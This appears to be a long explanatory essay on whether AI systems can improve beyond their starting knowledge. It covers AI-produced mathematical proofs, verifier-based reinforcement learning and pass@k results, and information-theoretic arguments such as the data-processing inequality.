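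The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis but has not accepted the AI proof. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the announcement had "historic significance" but that the rules date from before AI. The Fields medallist James Maynard was excited but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and he noted that nobody fully understands it yet. In The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Eugenia Cheng compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering.

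Her objection is about understanding, which the proof may not provide even if it is new to humanity. GeekWeek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* challenges the proof's novelty more directly. It reports that two researchers released a conventional 940-page proof in parallel, after twelve years of work. If their proof is correct, people reached the same result at about the same time.

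### Which limits still hold

Most problems that AI systems attempt stay open. Excluding the OEIS conjectures, Nexus and h1 each settled about 3% of the open research problems they tried. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao estimates that AI succeeds on only one or two percent of Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones. Announcements of single results, such as the Riemann proof, usually omit the number of failed attempts on other problems, but OpenAI published statistics on attempted problems with its October release.

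In May, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that successes clustered in combinatorics, convex optimisation and number theory, where Mathlib is well developed. Gaps in the library now look more like a large amount of extra work than a fixed barrier, because AI systems can write much of the missing mathematics themselves. Nature's *Anthropic AI 'formalizes' proof of Fermat's last theorem in just 11 days* (2026) reports that Claude produced a computer-checked proof of 13 million lines. Fermat's last theorem depends on the kind of modern number theory that Lean lacked in 2024, when Buzzard complained about it.

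Tsoukalas and colleagues also wrote that most Erdős problems were out of reach, "let alone problems that require extensive new theory". Six months later, the Riemann proof made that hard to defend as a general rule, since generations of mathematicians had failed with the theory they had. But Alpöge chose the direction of the research, and until people understand the proof, nobody will know how many of its 17 million lines contain new ideas and how many are long calculations with old ones. Such results are still rare, and it isn't yet clear whether AI systems can produce major new theory without a person to steer them.

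### Inside the closure

A Lean proof that uses only the standard axioms shows that its theorem follows from those axioms. The Lean certificate for the Riemann proof and the Lean proofs from Nexus and h1 therefore show that their results are not new in the sense of the ceiling argument. The unit-distance disproof has no such certificate, but its result is almost certainly in the deductive closure of those axioms too, because mathematicians accepted the proof by ordinary standards.

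Deductive closure could still limit a system on some open problems. Adamczewski points out that a conjecture may be independent of Lean's axioms, meaning that the axioms imply neither the conjecture nor its negation. No amount of search could then settle it without a new axiom. If the proofs are correct, none of the problems that AI settled in 2026 can be independent in this way, but nobody knows how many of the unsettled ones are.

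The language models were trained on a large part of written mathematics, so they did not start from axioms alone. But their training data can't have included proofs that nobody had written, so the systems had to find the proofs of new results themselves or with human collaborators.

Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis is true. Like the factors of 2^67 − 1, the hypothesis followed from axioms that mathematicians already accepted, but the authors had to assume it because they did not know that it did.

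## Language models trained against a checker, and the ceiling of the base model

Premise 1 of the ceiling argument is that a learner that only reasons from its axioms can reach only their consequences. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly written by people, rather than starting from axioms. The resulting base model can write a false statement as easily as a true one, so premise 1, which covers only valid reasoning, doesn't apply to it.

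Laboratories improve base models by having them attempt problems and rewarding the answers that pass an automatic check. Some researchers argue that this training can only bring out what the base model could already do. In their argument, the base model limits what training can achieve, much as axioms limit what a formal system can prove.

### Sample, check, reinforce

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks one at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can produce many different answers.

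Verifier training uses problems whose answers a program can check, for example by comparing a number with the known result or by running code on test cases. It repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. An update changes the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write the answers that passed and less likely to write the ones that failed.

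In a common version of the third step, GRPO, each answer counts in the update with this weight:

weight = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. As with AlphaProof, the model learns from problems it solves some of the time.

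Lean checks every step of AlphaProof's proofs, but the verifier for an ordinary maths question usually checks only the final answer. Training can therefore reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

### Giving the base model more tries

The claim that the base model is a ceiling became prominent with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It uses a measure called pass@k, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success is

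1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained against a verifier. They used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The maths problems ranged from school word problems to the AIME, an American competition. The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of harder quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 tries. Tests on programming and on maths questions with pictures showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already been trained to follow instructions.

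The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved after different amounts of training, both for new problems from the same collection and for MATH500, an easier set.

| Updates | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
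| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training nearly tripled the single-try rate on new problems, while the rate at 256 tries fell by about five points.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain the crossing by noting that training can push a model towards always solving some problems and never solving others. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on any one try. In 128 tries, it solves almost 100% of them on average. If training raises the chance to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, the model solves an average of 45% on one try but only 50% in 128.

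Yue and colleagues found direct signs of this ceiling. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base model solved 23 with enough tries, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the counts were 23 and 20, and the trained model solved only one that the base model had missed. Lucky guesses can't explain much of the base model's success. The researchers read its answers to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and 24 had at least one answer with valid reasoning. The base model also gave high probability to the text of the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems.

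They concluded that a trained model's reasoning ability remains "bounded by that of its base model". Some of their figures don't fully support this. With all six training methods they tried, the trained model was slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500 at 256 tries. On the new problems, the models trained with three of the six methods were ahead, by less than a point. A safer conclusion is that most of the gain from training disappears when both models get many tries.

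In the same experiment, the trained models solved between 24% and 28% of new problems on the first try. The supposed ceiling, the share the base model could solve in 256 tries, was more than 40 points higher. The trained models could have improved a great deal without solving any problem that was out of the base model's reach.

Yue and colleagues contrast their results with AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving from random play. Verifier training has to start from a base model because, as with AlphaProof, random text would almost never earn a reward. But nearly everything the model then tries is close to what the base model would have written, which makes it hard to discover anything else. Learning from a stronger model's solutions avoids this problem, but those solutions are outside input. A Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a leading reasoning model of early 2025, beat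 its base model however many tries the two were given.

Training for longer may also help. Nvidia researchers used a method called ProRL to train a small model for more than 2,000 updates on maths, programming, logic puzzles and other tasks. They reported in 2025 that it beat its starting model even when both had many tries at each problem, including on tasks where the starting model had failed every time. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so this was not a test of a pure base model, but it does show that verifier training does not always lead to the decline in the table.

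All these models are small by current standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base models behind their leading systems, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for the models that settled open mathematical problems in 2026.

### Ten steps in a row

Pass@k can make a modest improvement look like a new ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the per-step probability raised to the tenth power.

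| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 in a million | 169,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 35 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 3 |

If the model gets each step right with probability 0.3, it has about a 0.15% chance of solving the problem in 256 tries, so a test would almost always record the problem as unsolvable. At 0.9, it needs about three tries on average. The model could already do every step some of the time, and practice on single steps could move it from the first row to the last even if it never saw a ten-step problem.

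Wang and colleagues tested this idea on four invented systems of algebra. In one of them, an element is three letters, and combining two elements means adding the letters in each position, with A as 0, B as 1 and so on, starting again after Z. So ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. They trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma only on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, and the average success rate on that 22.6% was 60%.

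The paper treats a problem with no successes in 128 tries as effectively impossible for that model, which overstates what the test can show. Its example is a five-step problem with a 0.3 chance of success at each step, or 0.24% overall. A model with that rate would succeed about once in every 400 tries and has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128. Training greatly reduced the number of tries needed to solve such problems, but 128 failures can't show that the base model was incapable of solving them.

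Training also made Llama and Gemma worse at some of the operations they had already mastered, because the updates raise the average reward without protecting any particular skill. Independence is only an approximation, since a model that notices a mistake can go back and correct it.

### Combining skills the model already has

In Wang's experiment, practice on single steps was enough, but other experiments show that a model can master every step and still fail to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a Llama model a set of functions that change a string of letters, such as reversing it, under meaningless names like func_16. The model then had to apply several of them in turn without seeing their definitions. A blog post about the paper, also titled *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reports that the model did not learn to combine functions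 when verifier training used only single functions. When the training also included some problems with two functions, the model improved on problems with more functions than it had trained on. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers to such problems did not have this effect.

On problems with one or two functions, the base model again caught up when it had many tries. On problems with three or more, the trained model stayed well ahead at every number of tries tested. Comparing the models over many tries therefore supports a ceiling on the easier problems but a new ability on the harder ones. The skill of combining functions also carried over to a different task, using arithmetic to reach a target number from a few given numbers.

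Some studies have not reproduced this result. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models scoring over 69% on separate maths skills mostly failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. In *Select and Improve* (2026), verifier training extended chains of calculations from two parts to between three and five, but only if the model had already seen worked two-part examples. Without those examples it made no progress, although it could do each part. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand) goes further, concluding that reinforcement learning maintains the ability to combine steps but adds no new depth.

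An experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) accounts for much of this disagreement. It uses two operations on five-digit strings: F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu taught three small models both operations until they performed each one perfectly, then gave them problems that needed two to four operations in a row. None solved any of 150 test problems in 64 tries each. Qu gave some copies of the models 100 or 300 worked examples of combined operations, then gave all the copies the same verifier training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on a single try, before and after that training.

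| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 6 → 45 | 75 → 99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 → 0 | 5 → 31 | 19 → 87 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 → 48 | 55 → 98 | 96 → 99 |

Without combined examples, only Gemma improved. Qu later found that, before training, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. These rare successes seem to have been enough for it to start learning. The two Qwen models apparently produced nothing the verifier could reward. Being able to do each step perfectly did not help until a model produced at least a few complete correct answers.

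This also suggests why the Llama model in Yuan's experiment needed problems with two functions. A model that can apply single functions will sometimes get a two-function problem right by chance, and the verifier can then reinforce the correct answer. This happens less often with longer problems. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on chains of four functions was still below 3% after 80 million tokens of direct verifier training. Supervised practice on combined problems first raised accuracy to about 40%, and verifier training then raised it to about 50% with half as many tokens.

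### Which steps the verifier rewards

A steady supply of successes is not always enough, because the verifier doesn't show which steps caused them. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a simplified model that already has a fixed set of skills and only has to learn which one to use at each step. For each skill and step they define a ratio:

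ratio = chance of passing if the model uses this skill here / chance of passing if it uses another

Training makes the model more likely to use the skill at that step if the ratio is above 1, and less likely if it is below 1. If the right skill has a clear advantage at every step, the number of updates needed grows at most with roughly the square of the number of steps, which is much slower than exponential growth.

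The advantage can be tiny. Suppose the task is to decide whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s at certain secret positions. A guess based on the wrong positions is still right half the time, so passing the check is very weak evidence about any one choice. Barzilai and colleagues show that the advantage halves with every extra bit, which makes learning exponentially slow.

Barzilai and colleagues also give a small example in which the base model decides the outcome. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model must write two digits, each 1 or 2. The verifier accepts "1 1" after either prompt and "2 2" only after prompt 1, so always writing 1s passes every time and always writing 2s passes half the time. Suppose the base model writes a 1 with probability p at each step. An answer that starts with 1 passes with probability p. An answer that starts with 2 passes with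 probability (1 − p)/2, because the second digit must also be 2 and the prompt must be 1. Starting with 1 is therefore more likely to pass only when p is above 1/3. They prove that verifier training ends at a success rate of 100% if the base model's p is above 1/3, and at 50% if it is below.

A base model with p = 0.3 reproduces in miniature the result of Yue and colleagues. It passes 33.5% of the time on one try, and given 50 tries it solves both prompts more than 99% of the time. Training raises the single-try rate to 50% but lowers the 50-try rate to 50%, because the trained model never solves prompt 2. The base model solved that prompt 9% of the time, so the correct answer was within reach and the loss came from how training used the rewards.

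### What a base model excludes

Yue and colleagues support their ceiling by saying that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution. In one sense this is true of every language model, for a mathematical reason. The network gives each token i in the vocabulary a score z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

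Because e^z is positive for every z, every token has a probability above zero. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the base model gives a positive probability to every finite string, including every correct proof and every wrong one.

A network with random weights has this property too, so the property is not evidence of what a model has learned. The problems that a trained model "loses" also still have positive probability under that model.

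A base model changes the size of these probabilities. Suppose a question has one correct answer, 20 tokens long, and the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens. A program that picks tokens at random finds the answer once in 10^100 tries. A base model that gives each correct token a probability of one half finds it about once in a million tries. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the model finds it about once in eight tries. The set of possible answers is the same in all three cases.

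Yue and colleagues concede that with "an astronomically large k" (the number of tries), even random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer. They reply that the base model succeeds within 128 or 1,024 tries, which is a practical number, so their claim is about search cost. Qu makes this explicit by defining a model's support as the solutions it can reach within a feasible number of tries, because no finite test can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

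The program that picks the tokens makes some answers impossible to produce. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95%. If the correct next token is discarded, the model can't write it, however many tries it gets. Computers also round extremely small probabilities to zero, and the tests stop an answer after a fixed number of tokens. People can loosen all these limits, but the model then writes more nonsense.

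Sampling also needs a way to recognise a correct answer. Without a verifier, someone who receives 256 answers from a base model still has to work out which one is right, so the trained model's higher single-try success rate is more useful to them. With a verifier, the base model could in principle solve every problem whose answer the verifier accepts, by trying until something passes. Training against the verifier adds no problems to that set. In Dietterich's terms, this training is symbol-level learning for the model and verifier together. Whether such a closed system can gain information is a separate question that depends on the data-processing inequality.

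### A cost too large to pay

A defender of the ceiling can argue that a problem is effectively unsolvable if nobody can afford the search. This is right for a base model used on its own. If the model has a 0.3 chance of getting each step right, a 30-step problem takes about 5 × 10^15 tries on average. At one cent per try, solving it would cost around 50 trillion dollars, even though it is solvable in principle.

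But the model needs fewer tries as it gets better at the individual steps, which it can practice on shorter problems. The same base model solves a three-step problem 2.7% of the time, or about once in 37 tries, which is often enough to produce correct solutions for the verifier to reward. If practice raises its chance of getting each step right to 0.9, the 30-step problem takes about 24 tries. By contrast, no amount of practice adds anything to the deductive closure of a set of axioms.

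The reply still holds when a model produces too few complete answers to learn from. Qu's two Qwen models had mastered every step, but training against a verifier alone did not improve them, so the base model was a real ceiling for that method and budget. Adding a hundred worked examples removed the ceiling. The examples contained no new operation, and they helped by making complete answers common enough for the verifier to reward.

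Making each step more reliable also has a limited effect on how long a problem the model can solve. At 0.9 per step, a 100-step problem succeeds about 27 times in a million, nearly as rarely as a ten-step problem at 0.3. To solve it about a third of the time, the model has to get each step right 99% of the time. Each tenfold increase in length requires errors to become about ten times rarer to keep the same success rate, so a model that stops improving its steps soon meets problems that take too many attempts to solve.

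## Whether a closed loop can gain information

The ceiling argument based on axioms doesn't cover a language model that trains on its own answers, because such a model doesn't start from axioms. Several papers from 2026 restate the argument in terms of information and claim that a system can't gain information about anything without outside input. They rely on the data-processing inequality, which is an established theorem, but it is debatable whether the quantity it bounds is the one that matters for self-improvement.

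### A report of a report

Suppose that a mug is as likely to leak as not. The uncertainty about it is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. A friend tests the mug and tells you the result, but gets it wrong 10% of the time. The mutual information between the mug's condition and the report is the average amount by which the report reduces your uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once you know Y. The friend's report carries 0.53 bits. If you hear the report from a third person, who also garbles it 10% of the time, what you hear is wrong 18% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits.

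The data-processing inequality generalises this. If someone computes Z from Y, perhaps using random choices unrelated to X, then I(X; Z) is no larger than I(X; Y). However long you think about your friend's report, you can't get more than 0.53 bits of information about the mug from it.

### A model that trains on its own output

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the inequality to language models that write their own training problems and answers. Call the ability that the model is trying to acquire X, its weights after some round P, the data it then generates Q, and its weights after the next round P′. The derivation has three steps:

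1. The model computes Q from P and some random choices, so I(Q; X) ≤ I(P; X).
2. Anything Q contains about X came from P, so P and Q together hold no more information about X than P does alone.
3. Training computes P′ from P and Q, so I(P′; X) ≤ I(P; X).

The same is true of every later round, so after a hundred rounds the model has no more information about X than it had at the start.

The proof assumes that generation and training use no signal about X apart from the model's weights. Wang and colleagues note that external data and ground-truth verification break this assumption, so their result doesn't cover a model trained against an answer key. They also point out that the inequality limits total information but doesn't describe how a model uses it or when it runs out.

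Experiments by Wang and colleagues show how much a closed loop can improve a model. In one kind of loop, a questioner writes maths problems and a solver answers each one several times. The most common answer is treated as correct for training, and no outside source checks it. R-Zero, an earlier method of this kind, raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on seven maths tests from 42.6% to 48.9%. Wang and colleagues' own version, which gives more weight to unfamiliar material and stops training early, reached 53.6%. Their version isn't fully closed, because it uses a second, small language model to judge what is unfamiliar, but R-Zero doesn't use one.

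Voting can help because a model's answers together contain more information than any single answer. If the model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time, and training can teach the model to give the majority answer straight away. If the model gets the question right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and training on the majority answer makes the model worse.

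Such loops can get worse as they run. Wang and colleagues ran a plain loop for 15 rounds, and its accuracy on one set of maths problems peaked at 43.0% in the fourth round and fell to 28.9% by the last. The number of different correct solutions it found per problem fell by almost half. But this loop checked its answers against the true ones, which is one of the two cases the theorem exempts. The inequality therefore doesn't explain this decline, or the improvement in the loop that it does cover.

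Their measure of "learnable information gain" also differs from the quantity in the theorem. It is based on how badly a small model, fitted to the previous round's data, predicts the new round's. It gave useful warning, because in all six methods they tested it fell close to zero one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. However, a round of random gibberish would score very highly, so it measures novelty rather than information about the ability.

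### Zenil's argument about collapse

Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, draws a much stronger conclusion in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, posted in January 2026. In the first version of the paper, which he has since revised and retitled, he claims to prove that no growth in intelligence is possible in a closed loop.

In his model, each generation learns to imitate a mixture of fresh human data and samples from the previous generation. If fresh data always makes up at least a fixed share of the mixture, an ideal learner approaches the true distribution. With a share of 10%, the influence of its starting errors falls below 1% after 44 generations. As the share shrinks towards zero, rare phrases can disappear. A phrase that the model uses once in a thousand samples has a 37% chance of not appearing in a given thousand, and a successor that copies only what is in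 its training data will never use it. Small errors also accumulate, because too little fresh data remains to correct them.

This requires each model to imitate its predecessor, with nothing selecting the better outputs. AlphaZero and verifier training both rely mainly on selection. Zenil limits his result to systems whose ground truth is not "strictly encoded in a formal, executable environment". That excludes board games, formal proofs and programs with complete tests, where self-improvement has worked best.

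The first version also proposes a way around this limit, in which a learner searches for short programs that reproduce its data, as "print the even numbers" reproduces 2, 4, 6, 8. Zenil argued that a built-in preference for short programs adds information from outside. But that preference is the same whatever process produced the data, so it can't carry information about which process did. By the inequality, it can only help a learner make better use of the data. The revised version agrees that these methods are not exceptions to the conservation of information.

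Zenil and two co-authors illustrated the inequality with an experiment. They wrote 11,250 rules that each generate a sequence of 0s and 1s, and chose 48 of them as hidden targets. A program saw the first eight bits of a sequence and then added one bit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds.

| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on later bits | Hidden rule found |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
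| The true bit at a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| The true bit at the position the program was least sure of | 100% | 48 of 48 |

The closed loop never had more than eight bits of evidence, which can distinguish at most 256 cases, so it couldn't identify one rule among 11,250. Its beliefs fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so checking its own consistency would not have revealed the problem.

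### The Reasoning Trap

*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) applies the inequality to copies of a language model that debate a question. The copies see the evidence only at the start, then respond only to each other. If each round depends only on the previous round's text, the debate can't increase the information that the text carries about the evidence. Shin's theorem also assumes that the copies share weights and that the protocol treats their contributions alike. It doesn't cover debates in which every prompt repeats the evidence.

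Shin tested 16 set-ups on 300 scientific claims. A program split each response into separate statements and scored how well the supplied evidence supported them. One form of debate kept 88% of the accuracy of a model working without debate, but its support score fell by 43%. A format in which one model rereads the evidence in every round kept 98% of the score. When the debate ended in a majority vote, the score fell to 1.7%, partly by definition, since a vote contains almost no statements that evidence could support. The score is not mutual information, and human raters could not validate it because they agreed with each other hardly more than chance.

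Shin extends the argument to models that reason before they answer, claiming that longer reasoning makes the loss worse. The theorem does not support this for ordinary use, because each step of the reasoning can draw on the original question and evidence as well as on earlier steps.

Most useful calculations also lose information about their starting material. Shin's paper opens with the problem 84 × 25. The answer, 2,100, is also the answer to 42 × 50, so it doesn't identify the original problem. It is still more useful than the problem to someone who wants the product.

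### Can a theorem weigh more than its axioms?

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin made a related claim about axioms in the 1970s and 1980s. He measured the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 7s is simple because a very short program prints it, while a string of a million random digits has no description much shorter than itself.

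Chaitin proved that for any consistent theory with enough arithmetic there is some number L such that the theory can't prove of any particular string that its complexity is greater than L, even though nearly all strings are that complex. Suppose a program containing the axioms and a search through their proofs takes 10,000 bits. With about 15 more bits to write down the number 20,000, the program could search for the first proof that some string has complexity above 20,000, and then print that string. A program of 10,015 bits would then print a string whose shortest program is supposedly longer than 20,000 bits, so no such proof can exist.

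Chaitin concluded from this that a theorem can't contain more information than the axioms it comes from. This would be the purest form of the ceiling argument, but logicians have criticised it. Torkel Franzén pointed out in 2005 that it is false if taken literally. The single axiom that everything equals itself implies "n = n" for every number n, including numbers far more complex than the axiom. Panu Raatikainen argued in 1998 that L depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, so it does not measure the strength of the axioms. Cristian Calude and Helmut Jürgensen later proved a version of the claim, but it compares a theorem's complexity with the theorem's length, so it is much weaker than Chaitin's.

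Even a repaired version would have little bearing on self-improvement, because this kind of complexity ignores running time. Suppose the shortest Lean proof of some theorem is millions of lines long. A short program can go through all possible texts in order of length and print the first one that Lean accepts as a proof of it. By Chaitin's measure, that proof contains hardly more information than the axioms and the statement, even if the program would take longer than the age of the universe to find it.

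### Go and the factors of a number

The data-processing inequality also doesn't account for the computation needed to use information. The rules of Go determine perfect play, so a program that has the rules already has maximal information about perfect play, in the sense the inequality uses, before its first game. AlphaGo Zero still went from random moves to beating the strongest players in the world, without violating the inequality.

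Training does not increase a neural network's mutual information with perfect play in Go, even if the network, which starts with random weights, is measured separately from the rules. Perfect play is fixed, so its entropy is zero, and its mutual information with the weights is zero both before and after training. The factors of 2^67 − 1 also have zero entropy because the number determines them, so Cole's years of work added no bits.

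One could instead assign probabilities to the possible answers to represent what a person doesn't yet know. That person would then learn a great deal from the trained network, but the probabilities would not be standard ones, which treat every logical truth as certain.

The inequality therefore holds in these cases but predicts nothing useful, because it assumes that whoever has the information can do unlimited computation with it. Dietterich's later definition of knowledge made the same assumption and led to the same conclusion, that a closed, deterministic program never learns anything.

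### Information that a learner can use

Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2020, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It starts by fixing the set of predictors that a learner is able to run, such as all the programs that finish within a minute. The usable information that X gives about Y is then

(lowest average surprise at Y without X) − (lowest average surprise at Y with X)

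where both terms use the best predictor in the set. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what turned out to be true. If the set contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

Processing can increase usable information, even though the data-processing inequality rules out any increase in mutual information. For example, the product of two large random primes determines whether the smaller prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, so it carries one bit of mutual information about that remainder. Nobody knows a fast way to work out the remainder from the product, so for a learner with one minute the usable information appears to be close to zero. If a computer then spends months factoring the product and writes the factors next to it, the usable information rises to one bit, while the mutual information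 stays at one bit.

Wang and colleagues cite a similar 2026 proposal by Marc Finzi and colleagues, who use the term "epiplexity" for the information that an observer with limited computation can learn from data.

On this measure, a closed loop can improve by working out consequences and storing them in a form it can use quickly. It stops improving when everything it holds is usable, or when working out the next consequence would take more computation than it has available. Training can also make it worse by overwriting something useful, as seems to have happened in the loop that ran for 15 rounds.

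In a small demonstration, Zenil and his co-authors held the evidence fixed at 16 bits of a hidden sequence and let each search method consider longer and longer candidate rules. Accuracy on the next 64 bits rose with this search budget and reached 74.8% for the best method, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits. The researchers had supplied a list of candidate rules that included the right one, a large advantage. But the list was the same at every budget, so the gain within each method came from the extra search.

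The results of Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their 4-billion-parameter model practised on maths problems written within the loop, yet its score on a broad test of academic subjects rose from 37.2% to 56.5%. The loop can't have taught the model new facts about law or biology. The model probably became better at using what it had already read, although part of the gain may only reflect better habits in setting out an answer.

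Usable information depends on which predictors one allows, and nobody has calculated it for a leading AI system. The concept explains why a closed loop can improve and why it might stop, but it doesn't quantify how far the improvement can go.

### On which side of the boundary the proof checker falls

The papers that exempt verification treat the verifier as an outside source of information. Zenil includes game rules and proof checkers among such sources. This treatment is clearly right for a laboratory experiment but doubtful for a fixed proof checker, whose verdict depends only on the text of the proof. A system with its own copy of the checker could in principle work out every verdict before it started training. Installing the checker adds some information once, and the number of verdicts it then gives makes no difference.

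The inequality does not apply to the network's weights alone, because each verdict comes from outside them. It does apply to the network and the checker together, but that combined system can still go from proving nothing to proving theorems that people could not. Either way, the inequality does not limit what such a system can prove within a budget.

The second boundary fits the ceiling argument better. The argument concerns systems that receive no outside information, and a program that runs its own checker is such a system, so a fixed proof checker is inside the loop. The checker gives the learner the result of a computation, which is useful only because the learner could not predict it with little computation.

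An answer key for maths problems is a mixed case. The answers follow from the axioms, so a learner with unlimited computation would gain nothing from the key. But the key gives a real learner the results of other people's work, which the learner may not be able to repeat.

### Facts that could have been otherwise

The inequality does set a hard limit on facts that the system's starting knowledge doesn't settle. Whether the mug leaks is one such fact, because the rules about cups allow either answer. If a program's information leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, no amount of reasoning, debate or training on its own output can justify changing them. The same goes for the melting point of a new alloy, if the program has no information that bears on it, or the outcome of a drug trial that nobody has run. A program can become more confident by voting among its own answers, but the vote adds no evidence.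 If it learned the wrong year for a battle, for example, the wrong year will usually win the vote.

Most scientific questions lie between this case and Go. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that Mars moves in an ellipse, mainly from observations Tycho Brahe had already made. The inequality implies that Kepler's result contained no more information about the orbit than Brahe's tables and Kepler's prior knowledge together, but he needed years of calculation to make that information usable. No calculation on those tables could have shown whether Mars has moons. Asaph Hall discovered its two moons with a telescope in 1877.

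## What has to come from outside

Hall's telescope gave astronomers information that they could not have calculated from Brahe's tables. People also give self-improving systems axioms, definitions, questions and judgements about which results matter. A system could have produced some of these itself with enough computation. Others lie outside the deductive closure of what it started with, so no amount of computation could produce them.

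### Measurements

In 1915 Albert Einstein calculated from his new theory of gravity that starlight passing the edge of the Sun should bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, roughly a two-thousandth of a degree. Newton's theory, applied to light as if it were a stream of particles, gives half as much. Both numbers can be derived by calculation alone, and neither theory contradicts itself, so no further derivation could show which was right. In May 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse, and their measurements favoured Einstein's number.

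A system that held Einstein's theory as an axiom could have predicted the result. But someone would have had to give it that theory instead of Newton's, so the choice between them would still have come from outside the system.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* quotes their claim that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing". According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, the signals they want systems to learn from include resting heart rate, CO₂ levels and test results.

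Silver and Sutton also object to rewards that people give before seeing the results. Suppose an expert scores cake recipes by reading them. A system trained on those scores can't learn that a strange recipe makes an excellent cake, because the expert marks it down before anyone has baked it. If people taste the cakes instead, people are still giving the scores, but the system can learn something the expert did not know.

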